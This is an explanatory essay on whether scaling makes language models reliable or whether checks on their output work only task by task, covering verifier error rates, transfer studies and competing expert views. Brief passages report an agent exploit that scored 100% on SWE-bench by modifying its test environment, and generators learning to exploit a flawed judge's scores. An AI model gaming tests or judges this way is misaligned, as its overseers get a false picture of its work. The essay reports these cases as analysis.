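# Does scaling make language models reliable everywhere, or do checks work only task by task?

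## What a check does and what it means for one to transfer

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces new text in reply to what a user types. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to answer questions, translate, write software and summarise documents. The models make mistakes at all of these tasks. A common one is the hallucination, a fluent statement that is false or that the available source does not support. Developers can try to reduce mistakes by building a better model, which has often meant a bigger one. Users and developers can also add a procedure that catches bad output before anyone relies on it. People disagree about whether bigger models will eventually be dependable at everything, or whether dependability will continue to depend on such procedures, worked out task by task. Part of the disagreement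 comes from loosely defined terms.

Reliability here means how dependably a system is right, whether it behaves the same way when a task is repeated, and whether it signals when it may be wrong. Average accuracy measures only part of this. Two systems might each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, but one fails on the same 20 questions every time, all about tax law, while the other fails on a different random 20 each time. A user can learn not to give the first system tax questions, but can't avoid the second system's errors in this way. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) base twelve metrics on such distinctions, which they take from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where erratic behaviour is unacceptable even if average performance is good.

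Scale means the size of a model together with the data and computation used to train it. It excludes the computation a model uses while answering, for instance when it writes a hundred candidate answers and some procedure keeps one. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, treat that as a separate kind of scaling because it improves the output without changing the model's weights. The two kinds can produce similar results. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, sampled repeatedly from Llama 3.3 70B, a model without special training for reasoning, and picked among its answers with Weaver, their method for combining the scores of many imperfect judges. Without any change to Llama itself, the selected answers averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks,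 about the level of OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.

In that experiment, Llama was the generator, the model that produces an output, and the pooled judges were the verifier, the model or program that judges it. A check is any procedure that accepts or rejects a model's output without having the right answer. This excludes grading against a benchmark's answer key, which can measure a model but can't protect someone who asks a question that nobody has answered yet.

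### What different checks need

The easiest check to picture relies on an outside record. If a model cites a court case or a journal article, anyone can look it up to see whether it exists (reference grounding). Checking whether the source supports the claim attached to it (content grounding) requires reading the source and much more judgement.

Translation allows a different check because it can be reversed. In a round-trip check, a system translates an English sentence into French and back, then compares the result with the original. This needs no record and no French speaker, but it can pass bad translations and fail good ones. If a system translates "it's raining cats and dogs" word for word, the English idiom may well come back intact even though the French would confuse a reader. A good translation fails a strict comparison if it comes back with "begin" where the original had "start".

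Programs and formal proofs can be run. Lean, a proof checker, determines whether a formal proof is valid, though Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out that it cannot process every mathematical proof. Ordinary software has a weaker check, unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. These tests can be wrong. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) recounts the history of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs. When 93 developers screened 1,699 of its tasks, they flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from the set that passed this screening, and a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong repairs. One exploit scored 100% without solving any task, because the official tests ran inside an environment that the agent being tested could modify.

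When there is nothing to look up, invert or run, a trained judge can still be used to check an answer. The judge may be a reward model, trained on labelled or ranked answers to give a score, or a general language model prompted to assess whether an answer is correct. In translation, quality estimation similarly scores a translation without a human reference. Such judges can assess almost anything, but the quality of their verdicts varies a lot. Among the judges and reward models that Saad-Falcon and colleagues tried, success rates differed by as much as 37.5 points.

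The remaining checks use only the model's own signals. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) uses two: agreement among several answers to the same question, and the model's reply when asked to verify a claim. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), the model sees the question and its own proposed answer and replies true or false. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations and predicts whether the answer is wrong. Probes are similar to trained judges, since somebody has to label the examples they learn from, and where to draw the line between the two groups is a judgment call. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, counts a model fine-tuned to verify its own answers as an external check.

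A model that checks its own answers may miss errors because the check relies on the same misconceptions that produced them, and there is evidence for this. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models gained most from a verifier in a different model family and least from verifying their own answers.

The task limits which of these checks anyone can use. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) notes that some false claims are easy to detect because they break syntax, arithmetic, a formal specification or the evidence they cite, while others take the same expertise to detect as to avoid. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, sorts tasks along similar lines. Arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code are "fully verifiable" because the input determines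 the answer. Factual questions and medical diagnosis are "ideally verifiable" because the answer is determined once someone supplies the missing context. Creative writing and open-ended advice are "unverifiable" because no amount of context singles out one correct output.

This is a theoretical classification by a single author, and it depends on a choice about what counts as the same answer. Many different programs can meet one specification, and Majumdar acknowledges that code qualifies as fully verifiable only if they all count as one answer. The classification also concerns what is possible in principle, so a question can have a fixed answer even when nobody has an easy way to check a reply against it.

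### How much error gets through

Since checks let some errors pass, what a user needs to know is how many remain among the outputs that a check has accepted. Three numbers determine it. Let *e* be the generator's error rate. Let *r* be the detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that the check rejects, and let *f* be the false alarm rate, the share of right outputs that it rejects by mistake. Wrong outputs that slip through then make up *e*(1 − *r*) of everything the generator produced, and right outputs that pass make up (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*). The residual error is the share of wrong outputs among those accepted:

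$$\text{residual error} = \frac{e(1-r)}{e(1-r) + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

Suppose the generator is wrong 20% of the time, and the check catches 90% of errors with a 10% false alarm rate. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong, and the check stops 180 of them. It also stops 80 of the 800 right ones. That leaves 740 accepted answers, of which 20 (2.7%) are wrong. The other rows of the table show results for the same check on a second task, where it works less well.

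| Situation | *e* | *r* | *f* | Accepted, of 1,000 | Wrong among them | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home task | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 740 | 20 | 2.7% |
| Second task, same generator | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 660 | 100 | 15.2% |
| Second task, better generator | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 690 | 25 | 3.6% |
| Second task, better generator, subtler errors | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 705 | 40 | 5.7% |

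The check in the last row is worse than no check, since the generator alone would have been wrong only 5% of the time. Rearranging the formula shows that the odds that an accepted answer is wrong equal the odds before the check multiplied by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*). On the home task this factor is one ninth. In the last row it is 0.8/0.7, which is more than 1, so the check raises the error rate. A check lowers the error rate only if it rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, that is, if *r* is greater than *f*. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) proves an equivalent condition, that a verifier's accuracy on good outputs and its accuracy on bad ones must add up to more than 1.

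Lu and colleagues use a closely related measure, verifier gain, which is the accuracy among accepted answers minus the generator's accuracy. It is 17.3 points in the first row and minus 0.7 in the last.

These invented rates are plausible. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed the verdicts of eight language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93.1% of the right answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones, so *r* was about 0.49 and *f* about 0.07. If such a judge checked a generator that errs a fifth of the time, the residual error would be 12%.

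More attempts help only up to a limit. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) showed why in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. A generator that retries until something passes the check will pass more often, but a wrong answer is still as likely to pass as before. Iyengar derives the limit exactly, showing that for a given task, the chance of handing in a right answer rises with the number of attempts towards one minus the residual error.

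Asking more judges may not help much either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote over nine calls raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, and the share of right answers accepted only from 93.1% to 95.5%. The same vote did help on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

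The formula is exact for the batch of answers used to measure *e*, *r* and *f*, but those rates change with the difficulty of the questions. When Iyengar used averaged judge rates to forecast the benefit of extra judge calls on GPQA, the forecast was roughly twice the real benefit.

### Three claims that sound alike

"The system now makes fewer errors in law as well" could mean three things, which the table separates. The generator may have improved, so that *e* fell. The check may transfer, meaning that a check built or trained on one task still separates right from wrong outputs on another, so *r* and *f* do not get worse when the task changes. Or the check may keep up with the generator, meaning that *r* does not get worse when the generator changes and its errors become harder to spot.

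The final error rate fell from 15.2% to 3.6% because the generator improved. On the second task, the check still misses half the errors and rejects three in ten right answers. Anyone who saw only the final error rates would conclude that the check now works nearly as well there as on its original task. To show transfer, a study has to report how the check performs on right and wrong outputs separately, or at least hold the generator fixed while the task changes.

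Iyengar has a comparison close to that, in which the best method on one task was a poor choice on another. With the same model supplying the answers, picking the one with the highest Weaver score gave 86 to 93% correct on MATH-500, against about 81% for selection by judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, against 46 to 49% for a single call to one judge.

Testing whether a check keeps up means holding the task fixed and changing the model that generates the answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had Qwen2.5-72B judge mathematics solutions by other models. It rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves or make easily visible mistakes, while strong ones tend to make a mistake early, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

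Iyengar found the same pattern in programs. The share of wrong programs that passed the original tests of HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. These models are old, so the figures are a poor guide to today's rates, but they do show that *r* depends on both the check and the generator. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) concludes that a verifier must be measured on the generator's own errors, since it can do very well on random or synthetic errors and badly on the ones the generator makes. A model can still be better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one, an advantage called the generation-verification gap, even when a check passes a larger share of a stronger generator's wrong answers.

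### Scores, AUROC and calibration

Many checks return a score, and an output passes if its score is above a chosen cut-off. The values of *r* and *f* depend on that cut-off, which makes it awkward to compare one check across two tasks. Researchers therefore often report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a check ranks a random correct output above a random wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

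Suppose a check scores three right answers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong answers 0.7 and 0.3. The right answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, all except 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A cut-off of 0.75 would stop both wrong answers and one right one. A cut-off of 0.5 would stop the same right answer and let through the wrong answer that scored 0.7.

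Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 50 answers and 40 are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 30 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* applies calibration to single claims within a long answer, so the confidence attached to each claim should match how often the evidence supports claims of that kind.

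A check can have either property without the other. Halving all five scores in the example leaves the AUROC at 0.83 but changes the probabilities they express. A model that assigns 80% confidence to every answer and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers.

AUROC can also measure transfer. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained classifiers to predict wrong answers from the activity of individual neurons. They trained one on each of six domains, including law, finance and science, and tested every classifier on all six. Averaged over five small models (3 to 8 billion parameters), the AUROC was 0.783 when the training and test domains matched and 0.563 when they differed. The difference of 0.220 is the transfer gap. Classifiers trained on code reached only 0.585 when tested on code, so they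 had little predictive ability to transfer.

Other checks lose much less. On one benchmark of six domains, *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) reports two detectors that lose at most 0.01 AUROC outside the domain used to choose their settings, and another that drops to 0.51, about chance. So whether a check transfers depends on the check and the tasks. A check may also fail to transfer between models. In a small pilot study for *CHORD* (2026), detectors trained on one model of about 8 billion parameters did well on that model but fell close to guessing on two others of similar size.

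Sometimes only the cut-off fails to transfer. Iyengar compared wrong MATH-500 answers from Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. Under a fixed cut-off, 16 of 19 reward models passed a larger share of the 70-billion-parameter model's wrong answers. When he reset the cut-off for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, the count dropped to 9 of 19, about what chance would give. The reward models had been giving the larger model higher scores for right and wrong answers alike. A labelled sample from the new generator is enough to correct for this. Unit tests have no cut-off to reset because they only pass or fail.

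## Three positions on scaling and checking

Researchers disagree about what would make language models reliable. Some expect models' own error rates to fall on every task as the models improve, until few users need a check (the general-improvement view). Others think reliability comes mostly from checks, and that each check relies on something its own task happens to provide, so success on one task predicts little about the next (the task-bound view). A third group treats checking as a skill that a model can learn on many tasks and then use on new ones (the trained-checker view). The groups overlap, and the AI researchers Richard Sutton and Ilya Sutskever have each argued for parts of more than one view.

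### General improvement

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws on 70 years of AI research to argue that general methods that use more computation win in the end, and by a large margin. The program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed the many researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. Go programs followed the same path 20 years later, adding learning from self-play to search. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, statistical methods beat systems that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In Sutton's account, built-in knowledge helped in the short term and pleased the researchers, but progress then levelled off, and the breakthrough came from putting more computation into search and learning.

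He was writing about what systems can do, and the essay doesn't mention reliability or checks, so applying his argument to them extends it. The extended argument is roughly that a citation checker or a round-trip translation test contains somebody's knowledge of one domain, as the old chess programs did. On this view, such checks help now, but a general model with enough computation will eventually make them pointless.

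Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, offered an explanation of how a single cause could reduce errors in law, medicine and translation at once in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why next-token prediction could surpass human intelligence* (2023). Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. He argued that predicting it very well requires understanding the reality that produced the text, including the thoughts, feelings and ideas of the people who wrote it. If he is right, a model that predicts better also understands the world better, and it uses that same understanding in every task.

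Earlier in the interview, Patel, the podcast's host, had asked Sutskever to imagine that language models had produced little economic value by 2030 and to explain what had gone wrong. Sutskever said the problem would be reliability, because "you still have to look over the answers and double-check everything". He thought the scenario unlikely and didn't expect reliability to be so hard to achieve, saying "I really don't think that will be the case". But he compared language models to a self-driving Tesla, which looks as if it can do everything and still has a long way to go. He expected multi-step reasoning to improve through special training as well as better base models.

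In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025), Noam Brown, who researches reasoning at OpenAI, predicted that much of the special-purpose systems people build around reasoning models will "eventually be washed away by scale." Reasoning models had already replaced earlier systems of this kind. Developers had built elaborate systems that called an ordinary model such as GPT-4o many times to get something like reasoning out of it. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, did the same job in one call, and the elaborate systems often made the results worse.

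A common objection is that reasoning models learned from mathematics and code, where a program can mark the answers, and so should improve only in those fields. Brown offers Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for searching the web and writing a report, as an existence proof to the contrary. He says the models do extremely well at this task and people like using them, even though success has no easily verifiable measure. This counts against the idea that training improves models only on tasks that can be checked. It is weak evidence that the models are reliable, because people can like a report without noticing its false claims.

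Brown also accepts some limits. If a model has no web access and doesn't know when a person was born, thinking for longer won't produce the date. In chess, he would happily give a model a tool for checking whether a move is legal, but he objects to letting it take back an illegal move, since a robot that breaks something can't undo the damage. So on his account, some checks remain as tools that the model chooses to use, and the model still has to look up any fact it never learned.

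By the time Brown spoke, "scaling" had also come to include computation used after training. Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, attributes the progress since 2019 primarily to more data and computation, including the computation that reasoning models use while answering. In a remark quoted by Willison (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but that scaling continued once one counted the computation used after training. If a model becomes more reliable because it thinks for longer, that supports Brown's view but doesn't show that size alone would have made it more reliable.

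Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares models with people rather than with perfection. According to Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025), he cited factual quizzes in which Claude models beat human participants, and said that models probably "hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways". PYMNTS reports that he does not consider hallucinations a fundamental barrier to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with human-level competence in all areas.

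Sutskever has since become more doubtful about scaling. In the November 2025 interview that Patel published as *We’re moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this very fundamental. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he dated the age of scaling to roughly 2020 to 2025, with a new age of research to follow. His 2023 remarks still express the general-improvement view well, but he no longer looks like a straightforward supporter of it.

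### Checks that belong to their tasks

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor set out the task-bound view in *Is AI progress slowing down?* in December 2024. They expected the benefits of extra computation at answering time to come in problems with clear correct answers, such as coding and mathematics, for two reasons. Such problems often reward step-by-step symbolic work, which a model can do by writing the steps out. A right answer is also often easier to verify than to find, sometimes with help from unit tests or a proof checker. Their own study of retrying against an imperfect check found that, in many realistic settings of a coding task, performance peaks after about ten attempts and then gets worse.

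They saw neither advantage in writing or translation. If a model translates badly into a language with little available text because it has never learned that language's idioms, they wrote, it "can't reason its way out of this". That forecast would later be tested on newer reasoning models. The early results for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, fitted the pattern. It improved a lot on exams in mathematics, physics and law-school admission, less in biology and econometrics, and negligibly in English. The three described this evidence as spotty, and o1 is now a very old model.

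Narayanan and colleagues argue that a model may be able to do a task, but not reliably enough to do it without a human. They ask the reader to imagine a food delivery app that works 80% of the time. The methods for closing that gap, they say, are "often application-dependent" and differ from those that make models more capable. They concede that reasoning models seem to be more reliable as well, and that bigger models had brought improvements across a wide range of domains, year after year. But they question whether the newer methods will bring such broad gains. They recall that reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, had great success with Atari games but then failed to generalise much beyond games.

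In the 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei explains differences between tasks by comparing how hard they are to do with how hard they are to check. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but a moment to check. Building a website like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but anyone can quickly see whether it works. Some tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Others are harder to check than to do. Checking all the claims in a factual essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

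From this Wei derives what he calls verifier's law: the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking one takes seconds
- many solutions can go through the check at once
- the verdict closely tracks real quality
- the check can rank solutions by how good they are, and doesn't only pass or fail them

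The problem of finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons has all five properties. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes solutions and keeps the ones that score well, worked on problems of this kind. The diet lacks at least one of the properties, because checking it is slow. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI much better at verifiable tasks than at others.

Karpathy's *Verifiability* (November 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the history of computing. He argues that older software automated tasks people could specify, such as bookkeeping, while neural networks automate tasks people can verify. A task qualifies if the model can start a fresh attempt, make a great many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward for each. Other tasks have to rely on imitation or on what he calls the "neural net magic of generalization fingers crossed".

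Wei and Karpathy, though, mostly discuss checks used in training, which differ from checks that protect a user. Kim separates the two cases in *Rethinking verifiability*. A coding task may come with its own test cases, so a program can check the very answer the user wants. In other cases, such as competition mathematics, developers can train the model on related problems whose answers are already known. In this second case, the user gets a better generator but no check. Wei gives the answer key as an example of making verification easier, but it does so only in training. Verifier's law therefore predicts that *e* will fall quickly on some tasks and slowly on others, but it does not directly address whether a check from one task would work on another.

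Wei also thinks people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance. Reading code for errors is tedious, but once someone has written tests with good coverage, checking any number of programs is quick. For a question like "name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players helps but won't settle every case. People can therefore add checks even if the task-bound view is right, but someone has to do the work for each task. According to Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, running a model hundreds or thousands of times and keeping the best result is practical in domains where candidates are easy to check.

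A more pessimistic argument concerns the generator. Yarrow, in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists reliability as one of six unsolved problems, alongside generalisation, continual learning and others. Some jobs need to go right 99.999% of the time, and going from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9% is, the post claims, often intractable. One reason is that improving accuracy takes exponentially more training data. A simple model shows how that could happen. Suppose the error rate falls as a power of the amount of data *D*:

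$$e = kD^{-\alpha}$$

Cutting the error tenfold then requires multiplying the data by $10^{1/\alpha}$. That is 100 times as much data if α is 0.5, and 10,000 times as much if α is 0.25. Going from 90% to 99.999% accuracy takes four such reductions. These exponents are only illustrations, but the data required rises steeply for any α well below 1. Yarrow adds that the supply of text is nearly exhausted.

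The argument covers only one way to lower error, adding more data of the same kind. Reasoning models use computation instead, and in reinforcement learning the model generates its own practice material. Sutskever told Patel in 2023 that people train the reward function, which then works with the model automatically. Reinforcement learning gets around the shortage of text, but it needs a reward that tracks correctness, so it still matters which tasks have a good check. Yarrow doesn't discuss whether checks carry over from one task to another. The post also quotes Sutskever's remarks on reliability at length, including that he didn't expect it to fail, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion.

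### Checking as a trained skill

Sutton is an early source for this view as well. Sutton (2001) argued in *Verification, The Key to AI* that an AI system can build up knowledge and keep it sound only if it can check that knowledge without human help. Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, could verify a move by searching through the positions it led to, but it could not assess the human-tuned scoring function it used to judge those positions. TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon program, could assess and improve its own scoring function. At the other extreme were large hand-built databases such as CYC, which might contain the statement that birds have wings but had no means of testing it. People had to find every mistake, so these databases could never grow beyond what they could monitor.

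If Sutton is right, a separate check for every task has the same weakness, since people have to build and maintain each one. This is perhaps the best reason to want a checker that learns. He showed why such a checker would be valuable, but not that one could exist for tasks without rules or scores.

His more recent comments leave the same gap. In The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, he describes discovery as generating variations, evaluating them and keeping the good ones. Plain generative AI lacks the evaluation step, so it may produce something new and valuable and then lose it. Systems such as AlphaProof, for mathematics, and Claude Code, for programming, do better because a proof can be valid or invalid and a program can run or fail. The Decoder leaves open how far this approach will extend beyond programming, games and other clearly testable tasks.

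Researchers on general verifiers are trying to build checks that work across many tasks. They usually start with questions that have known answers. A model reads a question and a proposed answer, judges the answer, and is rewarded if its verdict agrees with the answer key. With enough varied questions, it might learn habits that are useful anywhere, such as testing each step, looking for a missed case, or comparing a claim with its source. It later judges answers to questions that have no key.

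Rubric-based rewards extend this to tasks with no single right answer. A person or a model writes a list of criteria for the task, which for a reply to a patient might include whether it asks about other medicines and whether it names the symptoms that need urgent care. A judge model marks each criterion, and the total becomes the reward. The criteria are specific to one task, which gives the task-bound view some support. But the ability to apply criteria may be general, and the method partly relies on this, in line with the trained-checker view.

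Web Directions' *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* summarises an interview in which Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two Anthropic researchers, discussed the generation-verification gap and whether training on verifiable rewards generalises to fields such as medical diagnosis. The two questions need separate evidence, because judging a diagnosis might be easier than generating one, yet a judge trained on mathematics might still judge diagnoses badly.

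In 2023 Sutskever was already hoping for a learned checker. He told Patel that the approach that would ultimately succeed was a small, well-understood neural network that studies and verifies a large one nobody understands. He was discussing whether advanced AI would behave as its developers intend, which is a broader question than whether an answer is correct. He also said that current methods of understanding models were not guaranteed to work on much more powerful ones.

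Kim makes the more modest suggestion that an agent could create its own checks while it works, including checks on parts of a problem. For example, a model planning a household budget may have no way to verify that the plan is wise, but it can write code to confirm that the figures add up and that no bill falls due before the money arrives. The skill of finding something to check would carry over to other tasks, though each check would still be specific to its own task.

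### What each argument leaves open

If the task-bound view is right about every existing check, nobody can rely on a detection rate from one task in another. A proof checker can't verify a contract, and a citation lookup can't measure the quality of a poem. But this implies nothing about *e*, the generator's error rate before any check. A generator that was wrong on 0.1% of contracts without a check would already do better than the 2.7% residual error that the 90% check achieved in the earlier worked example.

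Training against a check could even lower *e* on tasks the check doesn't cover. A model that practises on formal proofs might get better at keeping track of conditions and exceptions, which could help it with contracts, even though the proof checker is never run on them. Deep Research may be an example, if Brown describes it correctly. The Atari history and Karpathy's "fingers crossed" are reasons for caution. But an argument that each check works only on its own task doesn't show that the benefits of training against it are limited to that task.

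The general-improvement view has a different weakness, which is that someone still has to find the remaining errors. Suppose a firm produces 10,000 contract summaries a month with a model whose error rate falls from 20% to 0.1%. The number of wrong summaries drops from 2,000 to 10, but someone still has to check all 10,000 to find those ten, unless some signal picks out the suspicious ones. If the mistakes are as surprising as Amodei says, readers can no longer use their experience of the model's weak spots to decide where to look. This wouldn't matter for restaurant recommendations, but it would for drug doses, where one undetected mistake can outweigh a very good average.

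There is also the problem of finding out that errors have become rare. Suppose a tester examines *n* answers and finds no mistakes. If the true error rate is *e* and the errors are independent, the chance of such a clean result is $(1-e)^n$. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below *e*, the tester wants that chance to be at most 5%, which gives

$$n \gtrsim \frac{3}{e}.$$

Showing 99.9% reliability takes about 3,000 answers without a mistake, and showing 99.999% takes about 300,000. Confirming that every answer is right is easy for arithmetic or sudoku but close to impossible for legal strategy or diets, so the general-improvement view could be true for those harder tasks without anyone being able to confirm it. Its supporters can reply that steady improvement on many checkable tasks is evidence about the others. That's a fair inference, but it assumes that uncheckable tasks behave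 like checkable ones, and Wei and Karpathy give a reason to think they don't.

Sutton's history can also be read as a series of tasks with outside checks. Chess and Go have rules that determine who won, and researchers in speech and vision could compare a system's output with human transcripts and labels. In all of them, general methods replaced human knowledge about how to do the task, but the score still came from outside the system. Unit tests and proof checkers are more like the rules of chess than like advice on how to play it. A hand-tuned judge of quality is closer to Deep Blue's scoring function, and a learned check may well replace it. Brown makes a related point about self-play in his interview with Latent Space. He says that a model that plays against itself in Go or chess converges on a strategy it can expect not to lose with, but that self-play in mathematics leads to "really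 weird behavior".

The trained-checker view may add nothing to the claim that models improve generally. If judging is just another skill, it should improve along with the others as models get better. To be a distinct position, the view has to claim that a judge catches mistakes the generator keeps making. But if neither model knows a person's date of birth, training in judgement won't supply it, and somebody has to consult a record. Two models that learned from similar text may also share a misconception, which fits the earlier finding that verifiers help most when they and the generator come from different model families.

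Training a generator against a learned judge also risks teaching it to exploit the judge's mistakes. Wei observes, optimistically, that people can optimise virtually anything they can measure, and that includes a flawed judge's scores. If the judge overrates confident prose, the generator will learn to write confident prose, and its scores will rise whether or not its answers improve.

Brown, Clark and Amodei worked at companies that sell language models when they made their forecasts. Narayanan and colleagues say that industry insiders have commercial reasons for their predictions and a poor forecasting record. They suggest that Sutskever had an incentive to talk up scaling while he was at OpenAI, and a different incentive after he founded a company with much less money to spend on it. That is a good reason to give less weight to a forecast that any of them makes without an argument, but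 arguments such as Sutskever's about prediction or Brown's about Deep Research need an answer on their merits.

### Where the views part

The disagreement comes down to five testable questions. None of the people above has answered all five, so several entries in the table are inferences from their arguments.

| Question | General improvement | Task-bound checks | Trained checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
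| Does reliability without any check rise with scale? | Yes, on all tasks | Mainly where training had cheap, accurate checks | Yes, but not far enough to do without a checker |
| Do particular checks carry over to other tasks? | Perhaps not, but it stops mattering | Rarely | Rarely, so a learned checker should replace many of them |
| Do trained verifiers work on tasks they never saw in training? | They should, as judging improves with everything else | Poorly, except on similar tasks | Yes |
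| Do models hold a general signal of their own errors? | Probably, since understanding a subject includes knowing its gaps | No, or a different signal for each task | If so, a checker could learn to read it |
| Does checking keep up as generators improve? | It matters less as errors become rare | Only where the task supplies an exact check | Yes, provided that the checkers improve too |

The answers constrain one another. A general signal of error would help the general-improvement view a lot, because it could identify the ten bad summaries among 10,000, and it would help the trained-checker view just as much. A verifier that carries over to law this year will be of little use next year if it doesn't keep up with the generators.

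## Do larger models make fewer errors when nothing checks them?

On the general-improvement view, a model's error rate before any check (*e* in the earlier formula) should fall on every task as models grow. The best-known evidence to the contrary comes from a study by Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues in *Nature* in September 2024. They compared smaller and larger versions of three model families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, an open model from the research group BigScience. According to OODA Loop's *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense* (2024), the larger versions gave more right answers, as expected. But when they didn't answer correctly, they were more likely than the smaller versions to give a wrong answer and less likely to change the subject or reply "I don't know".

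In *The Most Sophisticated AIs Are Most Likely to Lie, Worrying Research Finds*, Landymore quotes Hernández-Orallo as saying that models "are answering almost everything these days", which produces more correct answers but also more incorrect ones. Those models are now very old, but the study is still useful because it separates a model's knowledge from its tendency to guess, which a single accuracy score combines.

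### Wrong answers and missing answers

Suppose a smaller and a larger model each get the same 100 questions, with these invented results:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 70 |
| Wrong | 24 | 27 |
| Avoided | 36 | 3 |
| Wrong, as a share of everything that wasn't right | 40% | 90% |
| Wrong, as a share of the questions it tried to answer | 37.5% | 27.8% |

The *Nature* study's criticism of larger models concerns the fourth row, where the larger model looks much worse. The larger model does better in the fifth row, which describes the same answers and matters more to someone who believes whatever the model asserts.

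Which model to prefer depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point, an avoided question earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses *c* points, the smaller model scores 40 − 24*c* and the larger one 70 − 27*c*. The smaller model scores higher only if *c* is above 10. At that penalty both scores are far below zero, and nobody should use either model without a check. In this example the larger model is the better choice wherever either is worth using unchecked, although its failures look worse.

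A model that knew its own chance *p* of being right could do better by answering only when the expected score is positive:

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer loses nine points, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure, but if there is no penalty for wrong answers, as on many exams, it should always guess. Hernández-Orallo recommended a similar threshold that makes the chatbot say "I don't know" to challenging questions. Landymore doubts that AI companies would want this, since it might expose the limits of their products. A threshold also works only if the model has a usable signal of when it is likely to be wrong.

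In the 2024 results, the larger models gave more correct answers but also guessed more. It's hard to say how much of this was due to size. OODA Loop attributes the better accuracy in large part to fine-tuning methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer further training, so the larger models were also the more refined ones. If raters prefer an answer to "I don't know", this training could teach a model of any size to guess.

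The researchers also looked at whether errors fall on the questions that people find hard, which would let users skip checking the easy ones. But the larger models got better at complex questions while still failing some easy ones, and no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest questions. People didn't reliably notice the errors either. Landymore reports that participants who judged whether answers were accurate were wrong between 10% and 40% of the time.

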